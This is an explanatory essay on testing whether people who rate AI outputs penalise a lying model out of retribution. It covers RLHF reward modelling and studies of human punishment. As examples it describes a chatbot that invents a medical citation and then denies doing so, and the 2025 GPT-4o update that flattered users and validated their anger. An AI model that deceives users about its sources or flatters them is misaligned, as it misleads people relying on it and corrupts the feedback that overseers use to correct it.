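# Telling raters that an AI model cannot change: testing whether penalties in output ratings are retributive

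## What raters are told, and what the manipulation tests

Raters score or compare the outputs of AI systems, either for pay or as ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sometimes a rater marks a bad answer down further than its quality warrants. This extra deduction, the penalty, can have two motives: the rater may want the system to improve, or may feel that it deserves a bad mark regardless of the effect. A futility manipulation is an experimental message that helps to tell these motives apart. The experimenter tells one group of raters that their penalty cannot change the model, because its developer has frozen it, is withdrawing it, or will retrain it without their ratings. A second group, in the live condition, is told that its ratings will train the model. Both groups judge the same outputs. If raters penalize only to improve the model, the penalty should disappear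 in the first group. The method comes from research on human punishment, in which psychologists and economists have tested whether people still punish when punishment cannot prevent anything.

Suppose a rater asks a chatbot whether two common drugs are safe together. The answer is clear and mostly right, but it cites a made-up article in a real medical journal. When the rater asks whether the chatbot made the article up, it denies doing so and repeats the reference. Judged only as a text, the answer might have earned a 3 out of 5, but the rater gives it a 1. If 3 was the fair score, the rater took off two points because of the denial, which is not part of the answer being scored.

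Both halves of the case are realistic. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 language models across 40 research fields, which found rates of invented references from 14% to 95%. It also summarises an earlier finding that invented citations always paired a real journal with a nonexistent title. Outright denial may be getting rarer, at least where developers train against it. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news item, describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess its misbehaviour. Across five evaluations, that model invented something and failed to confess it in 2.9% of cases.

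### From a score to a changed model

The best-known way a rating of 1 could change a chatbot is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in September 2026.

The developer first collects judgments as ratings or comparisons. A rating attaches a number to a single answer. A comparison records which of two answers the rater prefers, and perhaps how strongly. Developers mostly train on comparisons and often keep ratings as side information, but they can convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The severity of a judgment tends to be lost before training. Some early projects let raters express their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer won.

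Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability. If the reward model gives answer A the number *a* and answer B the number *b*, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

If the two answers have equal numbers, the probability that the rater prefers answer A is one half, and if A's number is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by minimising −log P averaged over all the pairs, which makes the raters' actual preferences as probable as possible. Choices that the reward model had given a low probability therefore have more effect on it. If it had given A an 88% chance, the pair pushes the two numbers about seven times as hard when the rater chose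 B as when the rater chose A.

The chatbot itself changes only in the next step, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them with its reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward model is one possible source of those signals. The update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Before release, the company runs automated tests, has experts try the candidate model by hand, checks it for safety, and offers it to a small number of users to see how they respond to it.

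A given score may never be used to train a model. Lambert points out that some applications use their users' preferences to train future models, while others use them only to compare models. Raters seldom know which is the case and may assume either if told nothing, so the live condition needs its own message.

### Where each message cuts the chain

A frozen model's parameters will not be updated again, though the model may stay in use. Telling raters that a model is frozen means telling them that their scores will not change it. A score can still enter a data set, and a reward model can still be trained on it, but the chatbot that invented the article will go on answering drug questions as before.

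With a deprecated model, one that its developer has withdrawn or scheduled for withdrawal, the link between ratings and users breaks at release. Even if someone updated the parameters, users could use the updated model only briefly, if at all. The message to raters also has some technical basis. Models differ in how they write, so developers prefer judgments on outputs from the model they are training or its close relatives. Ratings of a retired model are therefore less useful for training its successors, but they keep some value, and a determined rater could still hope to influence the next model.

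Telling raters that a model is about to be retrained could have the opposite of its intended effect, because scores normally reach a model through retraining. A rater who hears only that it will happen next week could reasonably conclude that this week's scores matter more than ever. For the message to work as a futility manipulation, raters must also learn that the developer has already settled the training data and will leave the new ratings out. Their scores then never enter the data set, so the model will change without any influence from them.

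These messages also differ in what they imply about the future, apart from the rater's own power. A frozen model leaves a problem that the rater cannot fix. A withdrawn model leaves no problem, and retraining may solve it without the rater's help. Someone who penalises in order to protect later users has a reason to worry in the first case and much less reason in the other two. An experimenter who pooled the three messages would be mixing these situations. (Whether raters believe any of the messages is a separate matter.)

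### Two motives for one low score

A retributive motive is the wish to penalise because the offender deserves it, whatever the effects. A consequence-tracking motive is the wish to penalise because of the expected effects, such as better behaviour. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, draw the contrast in terms of time, with retribution meant to even out a past harm and prevention meant to stop further misconduct.

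The forward-looking motive includes specific deterrence, which aims to discourage the offender from repeating the act, and general deterrence, which aims to discourage others from doing the same. In the drug case, specific deterrence would mean that this chatbot stops inventing articles. General deterrence is harder to translate, because other chatbots do not see the ratings. The nearest equivalents are a successor model that learns from the same data and a developer who sees the bad ratings and takes more care next time. Telling raters only that the model is frozen therefore removes specific deterrence but leaves much of general deterrence in place. To remove both, researchers would also have to tell raters that the ratings will not train any other model or reach the people who build the models.

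*Punishment*, an article on the uses of punishing, explains that specific deterrence predicts more punishment where a change in behaviour is possible. The futility manipulation tests that prediction on raters. It is needed because a single low score cannot reveal the rater's motive. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, observe that retributive and deterrent motives are distinct in principle but mixed in practice, since a punishment that the offender learns about both inflicts a loss and teaches a lesson. Similarly, a rater who gives a 1 out of 5 in the live condition both condemns the answer and trains the model.

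Asking raters why they penalised an output would be easier, but Twardawski and Hilbig avoided that method because people, including adults, give biased reports of their own motives for punishing. Questionnaires have another problem, which *Does suffering suffice?* raises about surveys on criminal punishment. A respondent who agrees that "retributivism should be an important motivation" could be endorsing a moral justification or describing what moves people. The manipulation tests only what moves people. A rater can penalise a chatbot because it seems to deserve it and still agree, on reflection, that a chatbot deserves nothing. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) make the same point about AI in general, writing that people may want to punish a system whether or not it is culpable or able to experience punishment.

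### Why the motive matters for training

If the developer also has a second answer to the drug question, one that is thin but correct, cites nothing and scores 2, the penalty changes which answer wins. The detailed answer scores 3 without the penalty and 1 with it, so the data set gains a pair in which the thin answer is marked as better. That pair doesn't include the denial that provoked the rater. The reward model has only the two texts, and unless it can tell a real article from an invented one, it may well learn that citing articles lowers the score, even though the rater wanted real sources and a straight reply to a direct question.

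Penalties distort comparisons only when they reverse the order that quality alone would give. If the rival answer had scored 4, the detailed answer would have lost with or without the penalty. Perhaps an answer with an invented source ought to lose to an honest thin one. In that case its fair score was below 2 all along, so the penalty was smaller than it looked and did not distort this comparison.

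Scoring the last reply instead of the first would create a different problem. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final turn of a conversation, and training then treats the earlier turns as context. The low score would fall on the denial, which seems to be what the rater meant, but a reward model could still learn the wrong lesson, for instance that backing down is always better than standing firm. Such an excess can occur. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, it admitted in 11% of cases to inventing something when it had not. But OpenAI was deliberately training for confession, so the figure doesn't show how often angry raters would produce the same effect.

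One distorted pair among many thousands has little effect, but a habit that many raters share is more serious. In one well-documented case, user feedback helped push a model the wrong way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift. Automated tests and a trial with users had both given good results. The fault in this case was indulgence, and nobody has traced a comparable failure to penalties, but a shared habit of penalising could reach a released model by the same route.

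A rater with a consequence-tracking motive can also distort the data, by exaggerating a penalty to make sure the model changes. But that rater has a reason to stop once the developer explains that only the order of the answers counts. The explanation gives a retributive rater no such reason, because the low mark was not meant to bring about anything else. If raters are retributive, clearer instructions might achieve little, and the developer might do better to give them a separate place to record their disapproval. Ungless and colleagues suggest something close to this, a structured way for AI systems to handle ridicule and other social sanctions, which they think may improve the quality of training data. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and a retributive penalty would be a case of raters following their own values.

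No known published study gives a futility message to people rating language model outputs. The closest design is in *Context Over Content* (2026), but its judges are language models, and they are told that their scores do have consequences, because consistently low ones will lead to retraining or decommissioning. Work that directly addresses the public's desire to punish AI is also scant, according to Ungless and colleagues.

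## What a penalty that survives the message would show

A penalty that survives the futility message points to a retributive motive only by elimination. Raters can no longer hope to change anything, and the most obvious reason left is that they think the answer deserves the penalty. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* follows the same logic. An offender now lives in such a way that nobody needs to deter him or lock him up. He reports regularly to a prison to be filmed in prison clothes, so the public believes he is serving a sentence while he is really enjoying himself on a tropical island. Many people feel there is still some reason to punish him.

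Philosophers can stipulate that the trick will never be discovered, but experimenters have to convince several hundred raters of something similar. A rater who thinks of a consequence the experimenters overlooked may penalise to bring it about. Any conclusion about retribution therefore depends on how completely the message rules out such consequences.

An easier method would be to vary the severity of the offence and see whether the punishment changes with it. In *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, 308 participants read about offences of high or low severity, on the theory that retribution responds to severity, while deterrence responds to factors such as whether others can observe the punishment. Goodwin and Benforado (2015), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, give a reason to doubt that severity separates the two motives. They asked 121 Americans to rate, on a 5-point scale, how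 much various features of a crime matter for each purpose. The harm done averaged 4.43 for retribution and 4.46 for general deterrence, and the offender's motive averaged 3.81 and 3.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. A rater who marks a flat lie lower than a small evasion could therefore have either motive. The futility manipulation avoids this problem because it keeps the answer the same and changes only what the penalty can achieve.

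### Three kinds of futility

Raters who are told that a model is frozen can't expect a penalty to improve it, but they may still hope that a bad enough score will persuade the developer to withdraw it. Punishment researchers call this aim incapacitation, which means preventing harm by removing or restraining the offender, whether or not the offender learns anything. A penalty that survives the frozen-model message could therefore come from a rater who cares only about protecting the chatbot's next users.

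Once the developer has withdrawn the model, incapacitation is no longer a reason to penalise it. Goodwin and Benforado used the same principle in an experiment about sharks. Their 407 participants read that a white pointer shark had killed a ten-year-old girl, and that the authorities had caught a shark nearby and were going to kill it. About half read that this shark was the killer, and the rest read that it was an almost identical shark that had not attacked her. The shark would die in both versions, so safety could not explain why participants accepted a more painful death for the guilty one.

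In a previous experiment with a similar pair of sharks, participants rated how much each one deserved to be killed. On a 9-point scale, the guilty shark averaged 3.64 and the innocent one 1.70. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, but guilt still made a large difference. Raters may likewise give a deprecated model only a mild penalty, and that penalty would still need an explanation.

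The comparison with sharks fails when applied to successors. One shark's death teaches other sharks nothing, and hardly anyone in a preliminary survey thought it did. But a deprecated model's successor may be trained on the same ratings, so this message, like the one saying the model is frozen, leaves general deterrence as a possible motive for the penalty.

The remaining message is that the developer is about to retrain the model and will correct the fault anyway. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, gave 46 students a similar case about a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first undergo a two-year treatment that worked in nearly 100% of cases. Prosecution and defence agreed that he would not reoffend afterwards, and that keeping him in prison would not deter anyone else. Students who had read a neutral passage beforehand still recommended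 around ten further years in prison. The study's main comparison was with students who had read an argument against free will. They recommended about five years, which is still a long sentence for someone who is not expected to reoffend.

Shariff and colleagues note that no participant explicitly doubted the treatment, although no real treatment is that effective. Their experiment had no equivalent of the live condition, in which the man might reoffend, so it cannot show how much of the ten years depended on his being cured. The treatment in the story works whatever sentence the student chooses. Because retraining normally works through the ratings, a correction message has to convince raters that the model will be corrected whatever ratings they give.

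Some raters may penalise less because the developer is already dealing with the problem, while others penalise more because they expect their scores to influence the retraining. Suppose the live penalty is 20 points, and after the message half of the raters reduce it to 14 while the other half raise it to 26. The average is still 20. An experimenter looking only at averages would report that the message made no difference and might take this as evidence of a retributive motive, even though every rater had responded to the expected consequences.

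The experimenter can tell raters that the training data are already closed, and can also ask them at the end what effect they thought their scores would have on the model. The experimenter can then compare the penalties given by raters who expected an effect with those given by raters who did not.

Testing the three messages in separate conditions also helps to identify motives. If raters penalise a frozen model but not a deprecated one, they are probably trying to protect the frozen model's users. If they penalise both equally, protecting users explains little of the penalty. Retraining is the worst choice for an experimenter who can test only one message.

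### The basic design and the retained share

The basic design crosses two factors. Raters receive either the live message or a futility message, and they score either a deceptive answer or an honest mistake that contains the same error. The honest mistake is included to measure how much the error lowers ratings without any deception, much as studies of hidden punishment include unfair outcomes that nobody intended.

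The drug case keeps the errors equal because every rater sees the same first answer, which cites a nonexistent article. When the user asks about the article, the honest chatbot replies that it cannot confirm the reference and probably got it wrong, while the deceptive chatbot insists that the article is real. Raters then score only the first answer. They might still reason that a chatbot that lies about its sources has probably got the medicine wrong too, but the experimenter can prevent this by telling all raters which statements in the answer are true.

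Suppose that raters use a 100-point scale and produce these averages, which are invented for illustration:

| | Live condition | Futile condition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 50 | 50 |
| Deceptive answer | 30 | 36 |
| Penalty for deception | 20 | 14 |

The penalty is the score for the honest mistake minus the score for the deceptive answer. The retained share is the futile penalty divided by the live penalty:

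Retained share = (50 − 36) / (50 − 30) = 14 / 20 = 70%

A retained share of zero would mean that the penalty disappeared when it could no longer change the model. A share near 100% would show deterrence insensitivity, the finding that punishments change little when their power to prevent future harm changes. In the example, 6 of the penalty's 20 points depended on its having an effect, and the other 14 did not.

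Without the honest mistakes, the rise from 30 to 36 would be hard to interpret. The futility message might make raters more generous about everything, because their scores have no consequences. Scores for honest mistakes would then rise too, say from 50 to 56. The futile penalty would be 56 − 36 = 20, and the retained share would be 100%. The deceptive answers get the same scores in both scenarios, but the conclusion about motives is different.

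Estimating the retained share precisely also requires many raters. Suppose that 200 people score each kind of answer under each message, 800 people in all, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each average then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and each penalty one of about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the retained share runs from roughly 46% to 94%, so the experimenter could not tell whether the penalty had fallen by half or hardly at all. Having each rater score both kinds of answer, on different topics, would usually narrow the interval, because differences in raters' general severity would cancel out, but it would also make the experiment's purpose easier to guess.

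If the live penalty is only 3 or 4 points, the fraction is too unstable to use, and the experimenter should report the change in points instead. On a scale as short as 5 points, many deceptive answers will score 1 in the live condition, which leaves no room for a harsher score in any other condition.

Even a precise figure of 70% would not mean that retribution made up 70% of the live penalty, because some raters may have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. A rater who would take off 20 points to improve the model, and would take off the same 20 because it lied, still takes off 20 when improvement becomes impossible. That rater's retained share is 100%, even though they also cared about the consequences. An average futile penalty of 14 could also mean either that every rater softened a little or that 70% changed nothing and 30% dropped the penalty. The experimenter would have to publish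 the full spread of scores to distinguish these cases.

### Other reasons for a penalty to persist

The simplest alternative explanation is that the low score is accurate. If the guidelines tell raters to count honesty as part of quality, then an answer whose author lies about it may really be worth 30, and a conscientious rater will give it 30 however the score is used afterwards. Under such guidelines, accurate raters would keep the full penalty after reading the message, so its persistence would not be evidence for or against retribution.

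The control separates the sanction from the quality score. Raters first judge quality by the guidelines, then decide whether to record a mark against the model, knowing that it won't change the score. A rater who only wants to report the truth has already done so and has no reason to use the mark. Some raters will use it just because it is there, but they will probably also use it on honest mistakes, so subtracting the marks given for honest mistakes removes most of this effect.

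A low score can also be a message. Raters may know that a frozen model will learn nothing and still want its developers to hear what they think of it. *Folk retributivism and the communication confound* (2013) points out a similar problem in earlier studies of human punishment: the punisher could expect the offender to know about the punishment, so people may have punished to express disapproval. The experiments in *Punishment* found that people expect a punishment that only communicates, much as a rating of 1 out of 5 does, to work as well as one that makes the offender worse off.

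*It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* describes an experiment with 1,959 participants that separates three things a punisher might care about: what everyone ends up with, whether the offender suffers, and whether the offender understands why. A rater who wants to be understood would have to address the message to the developer, since few people expect a chatbot that cannot change to understand why it got a low rating.

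To block such messages, the experimenter can tell raters that nobody will see the scores. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues wrote instructions of this kind for the games in *Folk retributivism*. In one version, the player facing a deduction knows that he might get a bonus and will learn of any deduction. In the other, he does not know about the bonus and "will never know if you have deducted" from it. The same promise is harder to make to raters, because the researchers have to look at the data. They can honestly say that the developer will receive nothing and that they will only examine averages over hundreds of people. A rater could still use a score to tell the researchers, though no one else, that people dislike lying chatbots.

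Even for raters who believe that the present model cannot change, the hope of influencing a successor model is another reason to penalise. Punishment researchers have met a similar problem in games that people play only once with a given partner. They traditionally took punishment in these games as a sign of retribution, because there was no future interaction to improve. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions this reading. As Crockett and colleagues observe, someone who learns of a punishment in the laboratory may behave better towards other people outside it.

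Twardawski and Hilbig separated these effects in an experiment with children by changing who heard about the punishment. In one condition neither the offender nor a bystander found out, in another only the offender did, and in a third only the bystander did. Punishment that only a bystander hears about can still deter others, and the successor model is in roughly the bystander's position. An experimenter could tell one group of raters that the model is frozen but its successor will train on their scores, and tell another that no model will train on them. If the penalty were 14 points in the first group and 9 in the second, about 5 points would be due to raters hoping to influence the successor.

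People who have marked down liars all their lives may mark down a chatbot out of habit, without asking what good it will do. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes a related case in which people changed their behavior to train an AI system and kept up the new behavior after it was no longer needed, although the researchers did not ask them why.

Charging raters for each penalty would make habit a less likely explanation, because paying requires a decision. Crockett and colleagues charged punishers 0.10 Swiss francs for every 0.20 that they took from an offender. Nadelhoffer and colleagues used both a costly and a free version. In the costly version, a punisher could leave himself and the offender with $4 each, accept $3 to reduce the offender to $1, or accept $2 to reduce him to nothing. In the free version, the punisher received $2 whatever he chose.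 Raters could similarly give up 10 cents of a bonus for each mark against the model, under either message. Habit would be a poor explanation if they paid, but raters who refused might still think that the model deserves a bad mark and simply prefer the money.

Habit and retribution may not be competing explanations, though. A rater who habitually penalises whatever seems to deserve it, and would defend the habit if asked, has something close to a retributive motive. The price mainly rules out raters who would drop the penalty as soon as they thought about it.

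A deeper difficulty with applying this method to models is that a frozen model loses nothing from scores nobody will read, whereas offenders in the hidden-punishment games lose real money, even though they never find out why. A rater who still takes off points is condemning the model without harming it. This fits a retributive motive in the broad sense of giving what is deserved, but it doesn't show a wish to make the offender suffer. The experimenter could make the penalty take something from the model, such as some of the time a deprecated model will continue to run. But users might lose by that, and the penalty would then have consequences again.

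Finally, raters may have missed the message or not believed it. This can explain the whole result in the worked example, even if no rater has a retributive motive. Suppose that every rater wants only to improve the model, and that 70% of those in the futile condition still think their scores will train it. If these raters take off 20 points and the others take off nothing, the average penalty is 14 points and the retained share is 70%.

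A manipulation check identifies at least the raters who missed the message. Before punishers could begin, Crockett and colleagues made them pass a quiz on who would learn of the punishment. Of the 193 people who started one of their games, Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded 13 for failing comprehension checks. But someone can correctly repeat that a model is frozen and still doubt it, so correcting for disbelief requires a separate question about whether raters believed the message.

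### Why a smaller penalty is ambiguous too

If the penalty shrinks in the futile condition, raters may have been penalizing the model for the effect they expected the penalty to have, but futility may also have made them careless, so that they missed the deception. The first explanation would fit what people say about punishing machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants thought that AI systems could learn from their mistakes, and Ungless and colleagues liken the role that people gave to punishing AI to training a model through feedback.

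Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how paid workers perform when they learn that their work will be thrown away. They hired 2,471 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to mark cells in medical images. One group received instructions that didn't explain the purpose. Another received the same instructions and a warning that nobody would record their work, which they had to acknowledge again in a quiz. The warned group labelled about as many images as the others, but less accurately. The share of cells they marked within two pixels of the centre was about 7 percentage points lower.

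In a survey after that experiment, the warned workers did not describe the task as less meaningful than the other workers did, so a rating study that checks its manipulation by asking how people feel about the work could easily miss a loss of effort. Slightly fewer of the warned workers completed even one image, 72% against 76% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Chandler and Kapelner presume that those who left would have done worse work than those who stayed. If so, the true loss of accuracy was larger than the measured one.

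When finding fault takes work, careless raters tend to look lenient. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a weak tendency among annotators, people who label data for AI systems, to save effort by reporting fewer errors in an AI system's suggestions. In the drug case, the rater has to read the follow-up exchange and notice that the chatbot is lying. Suppose every rater has a purely retributive motive, but 30% of those in the futile condition skim and give every answer a 50. The deceptive answer then averages 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 36. The honest mistake stays at 50, and the retained share is again 70%. The experimenter would conclude that nearly a third of the penalty depended on its consequences, when none of it did.

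Adding a good answer helps to detect skimming. Suppose that attentive raters give it 85. If 30% of raters skim and give it 50, its average falls to 74.5. If the penalty shrinks but the good answer stays at 85, skimming is an unlikely explanation. A lower score for the good answer is less conclusive, because raters in the live condition may have inflated it to encourage the model, which raters in the futile condition have no reason to do. To distinguish skimming from a loss of encouragement, the experimenter can ask after the scoring whether the chatbot admitted its mistake. Inattentive raters will often get this wrong, but attentive raters who saw no point in encouraging the model will get it right. Dropping everyone who fails the question would create a new bias, because the futile group would lose more of its careless members than the live group. It is safer to compare the groups' failure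 rates first.

Encouragement can also affect the scores for honest mistakes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal, after learning that it was already bad, alright or good at the task. They tended to reward a step if the dog had been bad before, and to give negative feedback for the same step otherwise. People who think they are teaching apparently score progress as well as quality. Raters in the live condition might therefore give an honest mistake 50, partly to reward the admission, but only 46 when the model can no longer benefit. If the deceptive answer scored 30 under both messages, the penalty would fall from 20 to 16, and the retained share would be 80%, even though raters had not become more lenient towards deception. The experimenter would need to look at all four averages to see this.

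Some of the controls work against each other. Telling raters that nobody will see their scores stops them from using the scores to send the developer a message, but it closely resembles the warning that lowered accuracy in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment. The conflict is easier to manage if raters give the quality score and the sanction separately. The experimenter can then promise to check the quality scores against an expert's, with a bonus for accuracy, and say that nobody will act on the sanction. A bonus may not be enough, since extra pay for the best annotators made no meaningful difference to performance in *Bias in the Loop*. A more direct method is to ask each rater what the chatbot said about the article and open the rating form only after a correct answer.

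## Scenario studies of whether punishment follows deterrence

Since the early 1990s, researchers have run tests much like the futility manipulation on human and corporate offenders. Participants read a short case and set a sentence, a fine or a share of the costs, and the researchers vary what the punishment could prevent. In most of these studies, participants barely change the punishment in response. This deterrence insensitivity is the main reason to expect that raters would go on penalising a model that cannot improve. But nobody in the studies pays or suffers anything, and most of the researchers varied how much punishment was needed for deterrence without making deterrence impossible.

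### Crimes that are hard to detect

Deterrence theory assumes that a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment (its severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught). When that chance is low, the sentence has to be harsher to have the same effect. A sentence also has to be publicized to discourage anyone else. Neither the chance of detection nor publicity changes what the offender deserves, so Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, varied both to see whether ordinary people were trying to deter. An invented article that few people would bother to look up resembles a crime that is hard to detect, so a rater who wanted to stop chatbots from inventing sources would have a reason to mark it down more than an error that everyone notices.

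In the first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated on a 7-point scale how severe the punishment should be. Depending on the version, they learned that such crimes were easy or hard to detect, or that the sentence would get a lot of press coverage or hardly any. The researchers also varied how much the offender was to blame. For example, an embezzler either passed the money to his company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on a lavish life and gambling debts.

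Blame raised the average punishment rating from 4.1 to 5.4. On a separate scale of sentences, it raised the average from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. Blame accounted for about 26% of the variation in the ratings. Detection and publicity moved the average by about 0.1 of a point, which was not statistically significant. Given the spread of the ratings, the true effect could be as large as 0.3 of a point, so the study is better evidence against a strong deterrence motive than against a weak one.

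The students might have overlooked the information about detection. Carlsmith and colleagues had not checked, because it would have seemed absurd to tell students that a crime was very hard to detect and then ask them how hard it was to detect. They did ask in a second study with 329 students, which contrasted a well-hidden crime that would get heavy publicity with an easily detected one that would get little. The students rated the difficulty of detection at 5.6 for the first crime and 2.8 for the second, so they had noticed the difference. This difference still had no effect on the punishment, while greater blame raised the punishment from 2.9 to 5.0.

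In a simpler study, the same group asked 138 students to sentence a company for toxic dumping, then told them what had changed since the laws were written ten years earlier. When the dumping now did more harm, the share of students who raised the sentence was 21 percentage points higher than when the harm was unchanged. When the crime was becoming more common, the share was only 5 points higher than when its frequency was stable, a difference that chance could easily explain.

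People also seem to give little weight to whether an offender will reoffend. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) ran two experiments, the first with 54 university students, varying the seriousness of an offence and the likelihood that the offender would commit similar ones. Participants gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, regardless of the risk of reoffending. The researchers later noted that this holds "except in extraordinary circumstances". Raters who think like these participants would penalise a frozen model and a withdrawn one about equally.

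*What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, the study of 308 people that varied severity, looks like a replication of these results, but its test of deterrence is weaker. Punishment rose from 4.35 to 5.28 on a 7-point scale when the offence was more severe. Whether other people could observe the punishment made no difference, but participants had not registered that part of the story. Those who read the high-observability version rated the punishment as slightly less observable than the others did, 3.29 against 3.49. The null result is therefore not evidence for or against deterrence as a motive.

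The study does distinguish direct punishment, such as insulting the offender to his face, from indirect punishment, such as gossip or exclusion. Participants were much readier to punish indirectly (an average of 3.71) than directly (2.33), and severity raised both averages by about 0.6 of a point. A low rating resembles indirect punishment because it takes little effort and involves no confrontation. This may make raters penalize more often, but it is not evidence of their motives.

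### Damages when most victims never sue

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and economists have a precise rule for setting them. If firms pay for only half of the injuries they cause, they should pay double whenever they do pay, so that on average they bear the full cost. With compensation *C* and a chance *p* that the firm has to pay, the rule is:

Punitive damages = *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

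In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) tested whether people's awards come close to the level that optimal deterrence requires. They recruited 699 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, and had each judge three personal injury cases. In one, a hospital had ignored complaints about a surgeon. Compensation was $200,000 in every case, and the text put the chance that a firm in this position ends up paying a victim at 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The instructions told participants to consider both deterrence and retribution.

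| Chance that the firm has to pay | Award under the economists' rule | Average award set by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |

(The middle column applies the rule to the $200,000. The averages in the last column come from a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few enormous awards from dominating.)

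Under the rule, the award at 1 in 100 should be about 25 times the award at 1 in 5. Participants' awards were slightly lower at 1 in 100, though the difference was not significant. The chance of having to pay was the only number that varied between the cases, so it should have been easy to notice. However, no participant saw the same case with two different chances, and Schkade and colleagues accept that a direct comparison might have changed the result.

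### Support for deterrence in principle

People who ignore deterrence when they set a punishment often say they support it when asked. In their third study, Carlsmith and colleagues told 351 students that a company had discovered an embezzlement but had not identified the embezzler. The students could assign resources to catching the person and to preventing similar crimes, on scales where 4 meant the normal amount. On average, they assigned 4.2 to catching the embezzler and 5.5 to prevention. But they assigned no more to prevention when the crime was hard to detect, and slightly more when a selfish motive made the embezzler more blameworthy.

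*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar gap in two nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected what those laws led to. Carlsmith had earlier concluded, from the information mock jurors looked at when choosing a punishment, that their motive was overwhelmingly retributive. Science News' *Why people punish* quotes him on that work: "people don't seem to know why they punish". The 308 participants in the study of direct and indirect punishment also fit the pattern. Those who endorsed deterrence more strongly wanted more punishment, but endorsing retribution made no difference.

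Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that people's motive for punishing depends on the question they are asked. In their view, people think about deterrence when asked how society should deal with insider trading, but about what a trader deserves when asked how to punish that particular trader. If so, a rater might sincerely say that ratings exist to improve chatbots and still penalise a single lying answer because it deserves it. Guidelines aimed at improvement would not prevent this, since raters apply them to one conversation at a time.

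### Mistaken beliefs about what deters

Participants may have wanted to deter but misjudged how to do it, an objection Schkade and colleagues raise against their own result. Hardly anyone without training in economics would think to multiply damages by 100 when only 1 victim in 100 gets anything. Someone who doesn't see why those odds matter for deterrence can ignore them and still care a great deal about future victims.

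Part of Carlsmith and colleagues' second study supports the objection more than they acknowledge. After setting a punishment in their own way, 96 of the students set it again as a believer in deterrence would. The instructions explained that crimes that are hard to detect need more severe sentences. The students raised the average sentence from 3.8 to 4.8, regardless of how easy the crime was to detect. When they set it according to what the offender deserved, the average was 3.7. Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that the original sentences were already based on desert, because 3.7 is so close to 3.8. But if people ignore ease of detection even when they are trying to deter, ignoring it is poor evidence that someone is not trying to deter, and only the closeness of those two averages still favours a retributive motive.

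Some evidence suggests that people understand deterrence better than this. In a preliminary survey of 117 students who had read short descriptions of both theories, 68% classified the chance of detection as a matter for deterrence, though they may not have known whether a lower chance calls for a heavier or lighter sentence. Law students at the University of Chicago do know, because their required courses teach it. Schkade and colleagues asked 84 of them about policies that tie penalties to detection, such as higher tax penalties where there are fewer inspectors, and *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* reports that substantial majorities rejected such policies. Ignorance is unlikely to explain these students' answers, but concern for fairness might. A person can want to deter tax evasion and still object to fining someone in Utah more than someone in California for the same offence.

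A better answer to the objection is to tell participants what the punishment will do, so that they don't have to work it out. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) did this in a postal survey of American judges, legislators, economists, environmentalists, waste-policy experts and heads of oil and chemical companies. Respondents decided what share of a clean-up bill a company should pay, with the government paying the rest. In one case, a larger share would make the company and others more likely to adopt the best technology for avoiding pollution. In the other, it would make them more likely to stop making a highly beneficial product. Both cases were on the same page of the questionnaire.

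Respondents charged the company an average share of 66% when payment would improve the technology and 62% when it would end production. Of 410 respondents, 317 charged the same share in both cases, 59 charged less in the second, and 9 charged more. The published counts do not account for the other 25. Blame affected the share far more. The average was 98% for a company that had broken government standards, 63% for one that had met them, and 47% for one that had also used the best available technology. Return rates were low, under 9% among legislators, so the averages may not represent the groups, but the same people gave all of these answers.

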